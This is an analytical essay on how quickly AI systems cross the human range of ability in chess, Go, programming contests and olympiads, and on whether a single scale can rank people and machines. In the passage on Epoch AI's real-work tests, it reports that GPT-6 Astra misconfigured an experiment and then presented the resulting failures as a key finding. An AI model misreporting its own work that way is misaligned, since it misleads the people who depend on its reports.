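The three-year figure for image classification depends heavily on which humans the machines were compared with. AI Impacts took its untrained level from five people who tried the task until they lost patience, and their median accuracy was 81%. The trained level came from one annotator who had learned many of the categories and was 94.9% accurate. The human range looks narrow partly because few people have tried to get better at this task, and nobody practises it from childhood as chess champions practise chess.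 With that much practice, the best human score could be a good deal higher.

Moving the starting point has a similar effect in chess. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish list of computer ratings that begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1631. A program on the list passed the best humans in 2005, only 21 years later. The pace differed less than the durations did, at about 58 Elo points a year from 1984 compared with 43 for the whole period since 1957.

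The range can shrink even more if its low end is a weak player who has trained hard. In an online discussion of Go, one participant pointed out that the decades-long crossing starts with people who hardly play, and suggested asking instead how good people would be if they all trained hard. He guessed that the gap between an unusually bad player and the best would then be about ten stones, a stone being one unit of the handicap that a stronger player gives a weaker one. He also thought that around the level of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, doubling the size of the model was worth about one stone. By these estimates, ten stones correspond to ten doublings, or a model about a thousand times as large. Comparing people who have all trained hard is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it removes differences in practice and leaves differences in brains.

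At the other end, "the best" may mean a typical expert or the top specialist. Medical Xpress (2019) reports a study in which Google's eye algorithm was significantly more accurate than general ophthalmologists but only about as accurate as retina specialists. The result may not carry over to other patients. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

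For some tasks, the record covers only the top of the human range. AI Impacts estimates that machines took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best player in 2011. It guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

### Language models in contests and exams

Programming contests provide the most detailed record for language models. Contestants write programs that must pass hidden tests, and the website Codeforces gives each contestant an Elo-style rating. Researchers can rate a model by guessing a rating, calculating where a contestant with that rating should have finished, and adjusting the guess until it fits the model's actual result (*When Elo Lies*, 2026). A Codeforces rating of 1600 is in the top 11% of active users and 2400 is in the top 1%, according to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented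 Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026).

OpenAI published its own ratings in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They run as follows:

| Model | Rating | Percentile | SDs from the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | −1.2 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 0.3 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 1.2 |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th | 2.9 |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the o3 result in February 2025. Over those nine months, its models gained about 4.1 SDs, or 5.5 SDs a year. Even a Codeforces user at the 11th percentile is well above most adults, who can't program.

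This rate exaggerates the general pace because GPT-4o was a poor starting point. OpenAI hadn't trained it to reason at length before answering, and a specialised Google system, AlphaCode 2, had already reached the 85th percentile in December 2023. The gain from AlphaCode 2 to o3 was about 1.8 SDs in 14 months, or 1.6 a year. But AlphaCode 2 worked very differently, producing up to a million candidate programs per problem before choosing ten to submit.

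A model's rating also varies with the contest. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), DeepSeek R1 was rated 1502 in the easiest division and 1055 in contests that combined the two hardest. OpenAI's o4-mini-high was rated 2052 in the easiest division and 1840 in the harder contests. OpenAI had used the hardest division for its own figures, so it hadn't chosen easy contests to make its models look better, but a single percentile doesn't show how much ratings vary between contests.

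The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) compares machines with the world's best school-age programmers. In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialised version of o1, which finished at the 49th percentile. A year later an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from the chip maker Nvidia scored 535.4 out of 600 in August 2026. The best human scored 498.27, a figure also reported in People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Nvidia reported its system's result itself. The team kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the organisers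 didn't supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 provide more convincing evidence that machines have passed the best humans. An OpenAI system competed in public against 12 of the world's strongest adult programmers. In the algorithm division, it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. OpenAI sponsored the event, but its system faced the same new problems as the human finalists. The system also won the other division, in which contestants look for the best possible answer to an open-ended problem. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that a year earlier OpenAI had come second in that division, and its models hadn't been good enough to enter the algorithm division. The victory came 26 months after GPT-4o's release.

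Olympiad mathematics took about as long, though the machines started higher in the human range. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that a Google system reached silver-medal level in 2024, taking two to three days to solve four of the six problems. Google and OpenAI reached gold level in 2025, but neither matched the perfect scores of five human contestants. In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both said that their models had scored 100%, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. These scores are the companies' own claims, although Xiaohongshu says that the organisers graded the answers. An investor who informally tested four other leading models on the problems said that each got full marks. A perfect score can't show how far a model is above the best contestants, so the contest can no longer measure the best systems.

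A reader of Greenblatt's post on effective compute listed the best model at each date on a virology test that compares models with human experts. GPT-4 Turbo answered 16.8% of the questions correctly, which put it at the 43rd percentile of the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 69th percentile in June 2024, o1 the 89th that December and o3 the 94th in April 2025, though o3 still answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly, which left plenty of room for higher scores. The reader fitted a rate of about 0.9 SDs a year, which would put a model six SDs above the median expert around 2030. The reader dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI released it that November. With the later date, the gain from the first model to the last is about 1.2 SDs a year.

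Here are the three rates together:

| Comparison group | Period | Percentiles | SDs gained per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codeforces users | May 2024 to February 2025 | 11th to 99.8th | 5.5 |
| IOI contestants | September 2024 to August 2026 | 49th to above the best | at least 1.4 |
| Virology experts | June 2023 to April 2025 | 43rd to 94th | 0.9 |

For comparison, the best of several hundred million chess players should be nearly six SDs above the median player. If a beginner is about one SD below the median, chess programs gained about seven SDs in 49 years, or 0.14 a year. Language models have therefore moved through groups of human experts at least six times as fast. The comparison is rough because these SDs come from different populations, but a large difference would remain under any reasonable conversion.

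### Calendar time and effort

Language models may have crossed the range faster because developers' inputs were growing faster. The chess machine at the top of the Swedish list in 1984 had a 4 MHz processor, and the program that passed the best humans in 2005 ran at 1,200 MHz, a 300-fold increase over 21 years. Redwood Research estimates that the effective compute behind language models grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is about 250-fold in two years.

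The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The full increase for chess was more than 300-fold, because the later processor also did more work per cycle and programmers had improved the software. Chess programs of that kind do their computing during the game, while the figure for language models refers to training. Still, much of the difference between two years and 21 could come from faster growth in inputs, even if the human range is no wider in chess than in programming contests.

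The history of Go supports this explanation. Programs improved little between the early 1990s and the early 2010s, when few people were working on them. They improved quickly after a better search method was invented, and DeepMind put far more resources into the problem than anyone had before. The participant who estimated the range at ten stones thought that sudden crossings mostly happen when a project's resources grow very quickly. He expected general AI to cross more slowly, because by the time it reaches the level of an average human, companies will already be spending too much to increase their spending as sharply.

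Go programs improved rapidly at the end, but the date they would pass the best humans was still predictable. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would do so in four years, which was only a year too early.

Some contest results also depend on how much computation a system uses to answer. OpenAI's 2024 olympiad system scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that contestants are allowed, but 362 with 10,000. One of Nvidia's models scored 304 on the 2025 problems with a single attempt at each, below the gold-medal threshold of 438. It reached 502 after five rounds of writing many solutions, submitting ten and learning from the scores. So the date machines passed a given human level depends partly on how much computation their developers were willing to use on each problem.

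Repeating a crossing can take much less effort than making it the first time. Ficek and colleagues trained a small model on 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger one, and its score on a single attempt rose from 130 to 280. This is closer to the work of Grace's mechanic than to her inventor's. The small model's gain doesn't show how much effort it took to build the stronger model, and the best systems have no stronger model to learn from.

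### Which tasks have a human scale

Forecasters can calculate a crossing time only where many people have taken the same test or played the same game. Such tasks also tend to have answers a computer can check, which makes them easier to train for. Language models may therefore be improving faster on contests than at most jobs. AI Impacts acknowledges that its best-documented cases are mostly board games.

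Some records also lack the lower half of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to measure how long machines took to go from poor to average and from average to superhuman, but found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts. The project turned to comparing the strengths and weaknesses of humans and machines instead.

Averaging only completed crossings makes crossings look shorter than they are, because it leaves out tasks where machines are still partway through the human range. AI Impacts, for example, described robots as somewhere in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range at handling objects, with nobody expecting them to reach ordinary human ability soon. Object handling will have no crossing time to include in the average until robots finish crossing the range.

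But the record can also omit very fast crossings. Calculators have always been far better than people at multiplication, so nobody can identify a period when they improved from weak to strong human performance. AI Impacts hadn't examined arithmetic when it concluded that crossings take decades. The omissions bias the record in both directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

### The 2025 dispute over Yudkowsky's chart

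In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the crossing had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

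Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, brought the reply to the forum LessWrong. He had long considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his allies being badly wrong about AI, and thought they had never properly admitted it. Another user said this was confusing, because the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above Einstein, and language models have no bearing on that. Shlegeris conceded he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky told him not to take anything back, and said that he himself really had been wrong about how long it would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

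Yudkowsky admitted the error about time, but others still defended the chart. One commenter argued that it was about design and resources, and that it had held up well on both. The best models of 2025 have much the same architecture and training as weaker ones, with a number of small improvements. On this view, GPT-5 differs from Meta's weaker Llama 4 roughly as Einstein differs from the village idiot. The commenter also thought the chart implied that the computers, energy and code behind the best models of 2025 would be enough to build a superintelligence, if people knew how. As partial support, he noted that developers could by then train a model as good as GPT-4 with far fewer resources than the original needed.

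This defence may be right about the models, but accepting it means giving up the forecast that people drew from the chart. If engineers need years to find the few small improvements that separate a weak model from a strong one, a small difference in design doesn't guarantee a small development effort. The fast-crossing argument depended on that guarantee to get from brains to engineering. The claim about superintelligence is also untested, since nobody has built one with those resources.

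Others defended the chart by arguing that language models are a special case. Imitating ordinary writing takes a model to a rough human level in months of training, they said, but brilliant writing is scarce, so further gains require years of research. A different kind of AI might still cross the range quickly. An opponent replied that the usual measures showed no slowdown after the period when developers were rapidly scaling up this kind of training, and that progress had, if anything, become faster. The two sides disagreed partly because the defenders were comparing stages in the making of a single model, while the opponent was comparing successive models.

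A related suggestion was that models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. They need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and adding knowledge may raise performance more slowly than adding intelligence would. If so, models would take longer to cross the human range than the chart implied, even if small changes to a brain separate weak thinkers from geniuses.

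The participants also disagreed about how fast a rise Yudkowsky had originally predicted. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he had described a "fast" rise in capability as one that takes weeks or hours, not years or decades. But that claim was about AI reaching far beyond everyone else, not about the distance between two humans. Someone who had worked at his institute remembered him expecting AI to go from almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Another commenter said that even if AI took ten more years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, the line would look nearly vertical to him.

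Yudkowsky had noticed the problem earlier, saying that GPT-4 was staying in a strange, nearly human region for longer than he had imagined. In a question posted on LessWrong around the same time, a user reasoned that if GPT-2 was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee and GPT-4, four years later, was above the village idiot, then an Einstein should have followed within about a year. It didn't, although the prediction depends on whether GPT-4 can be compared with any human at all.

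### What different crossing times would mean

A crossing of a few days would confirm the strongest reading of the chart, but only if AI systems weren't yet doing much of the research. At recent growth rates, effective compute increases by about 2% in three days. If such a small increase took an ordinary model from the village idiot to Einstein, the engineering effort needed to get from one to the other would also have to be very small. If thousands of AI systems had done the research behind those three days of improvement, the crossing would be evidence for Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement, but only weak evidence about the human range.

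A crossing of several years fits more of the views. AI research has lasted more than seventy years, so such a crossing would fit Bostrom's claim that reaching the village idiot takes longer than going on from there. It would also fit Greenblatt's exchange rate, which implies about four years for six SDs. The contest results fall in this range, and the 26 months from GPT-4o to the AtCoder victory are only about 3% of AI's history, counted from Yudkowsky's starting point. A crossing this short would count against Alexander's invented scales, on which most of a machine's progress lies between the village idiot and Einstein, unless machines had started to improve much faster on the way.

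If machines took decades to cross the human range while developers kept increasing their inputs at the present rate, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of human intelligence as a thin layer of icing. It would be much weaker evidence if the growth in inputs slowed. Suppose that six SDs require five OOMs of effective compute, as Greenblatt's rate implies, and that shortages of money, electricity or new ideas slowed growth to one OOM every ten years. The crossing would then take fifty years.

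## Whether machine ability runs along the human scale

A crossing time for chess applies only to chess. To forecast when AI will match the best humans in general, forecasters have to combine many tasks into one score and place people and machines on the same scale. Yudkowsky's chart and every estimate of SDs per OOM do this. But machines are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a single score may describe their ability poorly.

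### Human groups on a machine scale

The scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can rank models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It works like item response theory, with a model's capability in place of a person's ability and a whole benchmark in place of a question. The resulting numbers are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro's capability of 2.54, for example, means little to anyone outside the field.

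In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to give these numbers meaning by adding human scores to the database. It collected scores on the same benchmarks from published studies, sorted them into four tiers by expertise, and entered each tier as if it were another model. It also added "committees", which combine the answers of several people.

| Group | Who the people are | Capability | When leading models reached it |
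| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average human | Online crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | People with or studying for a doctorate in the subject | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Experts' combined answers | 2.97 | Not yet |
| Top performer | Exceptional individuals | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

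GPT-5 was the strongest model in the database, at 2.81. To forecast when models would reach the top tier, the Lab took the three most capable models at each date and extended their trend in a straight line. The forecast was October 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

The first three tiers are almost exactly one unit apart, and models took a little over a year to cover each gap. The forecast implies a slightly slower pace, because GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 1.72 units below the top tier. On these figures, machines would take about five years to get from the average person to the best. That is longer than the 26 months machines took after GPT-4o to beat the best competitive programmers, but much shorter than the decades they needed in chess.

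The human scores are much weaker evidence than the model scores. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, tools and incentives. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, one group of experts scored 70% and another 81%. The experts' 90% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is an estimate by the test's makers. In the Lab's list of technical scores, the top tier has only two, both 90%. One is from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on a set of competition problems, and the other is from the best player of a game about locating photographs. The ten-month confidence interval looks too narrow for a target based on two people's scores.

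Some tests also exaggerate the gap between tiers. Skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test's makers had selected questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection lowers generalists' scores and raises experts' scores, regardless of the real gap between them.

### How average people came out above experts

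The tiers are in the expected order only because the Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks. When it included all of them, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

The scale measures difficulty by how much AI models struggle, and models have struggled with some common-sense tests that people find easy. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, nine ordinary people averaged 84%. On a test of visual physics, three volunteers got everything right. Researchers gave such tests mostly to ordinary people, and gave experts mostly hard science tests.

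A simplified example shows how this reverses the order. Suppose that models find SimpleBench and GPQA Diamond equally hard, so both have a difficulty of 2, and that scores follow the S-shaped curve from test theory with k = 1, for capability C and difficulty D:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(C − D)))

The calculation then gives an average person who scores 84% on SimpleBench a capability of 3.6, but an expert who scores 70% on GPQA Diamond only 2.8. Nobody has asked the expert the trick questions or the average person the science questions, so there are no scores to correct the mistake.

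Now suppose everyone takes both tests. Average people guess on the science test and get 25%, and experts do as well as anyone on the trick questions. The best-fitting capability falls to 2.2 for the average person and rises to 3.2 for the expert. The Lab similarly added its own estimates of the missing scores, and most expert groups moved back above average humans. It concluded that missing data probably caused the anomaly, though average humans still ranked higher than they should.

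More data would probably correct the order, but one number still wouldn't describe an average person well. In the example, a capability of 2.2 predicts that this person will score 54% on both tests, while the real scores are 84% and 25%. The two tests are equally hard for models but not for people, so no single capability number can fit both of this person's scores.

For its main results, the Lab kept benchmarks, mostly technical and scientific, that rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for people and models. This is a reasonable way to build a usable scale, but the tidy order of the tiers isn't independent evidence that human and machine ability follow a single order of difficulty, because the Lab removed the tests on which they clearly don't.

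### Why skills go together in people and in models

A person who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly also answer a simple question about the order of events, because everyone learns to do that in childhood, long before they could earn a doctorate. A language model learns both skills from text and doesn't have to learn the simpler one first, so it can be good at the chemistry and bad at the simple question.

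People's skills also correlate because they share causes. A mutation that affects neurons throughout the brain can weaken several abilities at once, and so can a serious illness or a lack of schooling. Some skills help with others, as reading does with almost every school subject. The general factor g may reflect all of these effects.

Even so, a single number leaves out a lot about a person. If two skills each correlate with g at 0.7 and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. People two SDs above average at one skill will therefore typically be only about one SD above average at the other.

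Models' skills have different common causes, mainly the amount of compute and data and the quality of the algorithms. Researchers study the correlations among models' scores with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could produce them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab cites studies by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ruan and colleagues (2024), Kipnis and colleagues (2025) and Maia Polo and colleagues (2025). These studies found that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning, language modelling and following instructions, could summarise models' results on many benchmarks. The Lab also cites *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis whose title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, as evidence that models differ in more than overall capability.

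The correlation between models' skills depends on which models researchers compare. Suppose a model's score on each skill is its overall level plus a strength specific to that skill, and the specific strengths have a standard deviation of one point. Across models of many sizes and years, overall levels might have a standard deviation of three points, and two skills would then correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among the leading models of a single season, that standard deviation might be half a point, and the correlation would be 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. A single overall score can therefore describe years of progress well but poorly predict which of today's best models is better at a given task.

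Results for 2026 models fit this pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), based on the Rosetta method, combines benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI also calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Mathematics and software engineering are both technical fields, where a single scale should work best.

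A strong general factor among models also wouldn't show that people have the same one. Larger models might be better than smaller ones at both chemistry and common sense, just as some people are better than others at both, so each group could be ranked on its own scale. But if models master chemistry before common sense and people do the reverse, an improving model won't pass through the human levels in order.

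### Averaging out at the human level

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander suggested that machines might not spend much time at a human level of ability. Self-driving cars in 2017 had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but they were much worse at coping with ice or with animals running onto the road. Perhaps the cars were superhuman at some parts of driving and subhuman at others, and only their average was within the human range. Similarly, for years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people were still better at parts of chess, and teams of a person and a computer outplayed a computer alone.

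This could reconcile Yudkowsky's chart with slow progress. Suppose a job requires ten skills, and a machine starts on a new one every two years and takes one year to cross the human range in each. Its average across the ten skills will take 19 years to cross that range. A slow crossing on a broad test is therefore weak evidence that the human range is wide.

Alexander did not doubt that machines' abilities were uneven in this way, but he was surprised that their average so often fell within the narrow range of human ability. A commenter replied that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance. Nobody organises one for compiling spreadsheets, which computers would win easily, or for charming voters, which they would have lost. This seems a good answer, because if people choose tasks on which machines are close to human level, then finding many machines near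 that level is weak evidence of how wide the human range is.

An average also depends on how much each skill counts. Suppose a machine scores 90 on one skill and 30 on another, while a person scores 60 on both. With equal weights, they tie at 60. If the first skill counts for 70% of the total, the machine's average rises to 72, and if it counts for 30%, the machine's average falls to 48, while the person's stays at 60 in both cases.

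### The case against a linear scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that this problem has no solution. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are so many possible goals and environments, and so many ways to divide them up, that nobody can list and weight them without making arbitrary choices. A system might score 3.56 under one model of general intelligence and very differently under an equally plausible one.

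Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that choosing human tasks as the standard doesn't help, because people are good at a peculiar selection of things. Children learn language easily, but most adults struggle with abstract logic and can hold very little in working memory. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours "familiar" and others "strange". They expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman abilities with failures that hardly any person would make, without ever going through a stage of being humanlike overall. They are developing an idea of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warned that people who expect such a stage before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

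Their argument applies both to people who overrate AI and to people who underrate it. An IQ test may measure something broad in people, because in humans doing well on its puzzles correlates with other abilities, but a language model's score doesn't imply the same breadth. This is a serious problem for forecasts that convert compute into IQ points, including the estimate from test theory. A ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent either, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack general intelligence. Some image classifiers mislabel pictures after changes too small for people to see. Critics took this as proof that the classifiers understood nothing, but Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't perceive.

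Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner to show that human skills correlate poorly. This part of their case is weaker than the rest, because Gardner's view conflicts with the correlations that g is based on. They don't need the claim, though, since skills could correlate strongly in people but weakly in machines.

Forecasters also don't need a scale free of arbitrary choices. If one system is better than another at every task, any set of weights will put it ahead. Where the results are mixed, a forecaster can choose weights that suit the question, as Davidson did when he weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. Such a scale measures usefulness for some purpose rather than intelligence, which is enough to forecast when AI will automate that kind of work. But the forecaster then has to test machines on that work instead of inferring the result from an exam.

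### Leading models at real work

Epoch AI has run such a test with tasks from its own office. In results published on 17 November 2026, none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of the ECI (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

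The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

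Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, partly because they may be meeting the easier criteria. Completing a task also requires meeting all of its criteria. If a task had ten criteria and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 90% each, it would do so 35% of the time. A model can therefore improve steadily for years without completing much work, and then start completing a lot of it. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

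AI systems still fall short of professionals on most paid freelance projects, but they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI's work on such projects as at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index first came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The later models also had better supporting software, so the increase isn't entirely due to the models themselves.

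Given these results, it is misleading to say without qualification that AI passed domain experts in 2025. A reader of the Lab's study objected that this clearly couldn't be true, because experts and even average people still have jobs. The Lab replied that its claim covered only technical and scientific benchmarks, where experts had taken the same tests in limited time and done worse than leading models. Both are right, because experts' jobs include judgement, unclear instructions and long projects, which the benchmarks leave out.

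### Where one scale is good enough

A defender of the single scale can accept all this and reply that the scale still predicts well within technical tasks, even if it doesn't capture the whole of intelligence. On the benchmarks that the Lab kept, the human tiers come out in a sensible order, and leading models passed the first three at a fairly steady pace. A forecaster who had seen models pass the average person in late 2022 and skilled generalists in early 2024 could have extended the line and correctly expected them to reach domain experts in 2025.

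The reply is good, but it limits the forecast to work that resembles the benchmarks. Even for such work, the scale predicts the average across skills better than it predicts any one skill. For example, an OpenAI system had beaten the world's best competitive programmers by July 2026, fifteen months before the Lab's forecast date for top performers.

The comparison is fair when people and models have done the same tasks under similar conditions, and when the tasks that are harder for people are mostly harder for models too. Each human group also has to have done both easy and hard tasks, or the error that put average people above experts can recur. Researchers could check all this by fitting the scale to some of the tasks and testing whether it predicts each group's scores on the rest.

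Well-defined problems in mathematics, science and programming come closest to meeting these conditions. Planning a research project doesn't yet meet them, because models can do well on technical tests and still make experimental mistakes that a competent researcher would notice. Forecasts of takeoff depend on both kinds of work. The rate of improvement on exams may therefore be a fair guide to how quickly AI will get better at writing the code for an experiment, but not to how quickly it will get better at choosing which experiment to run.
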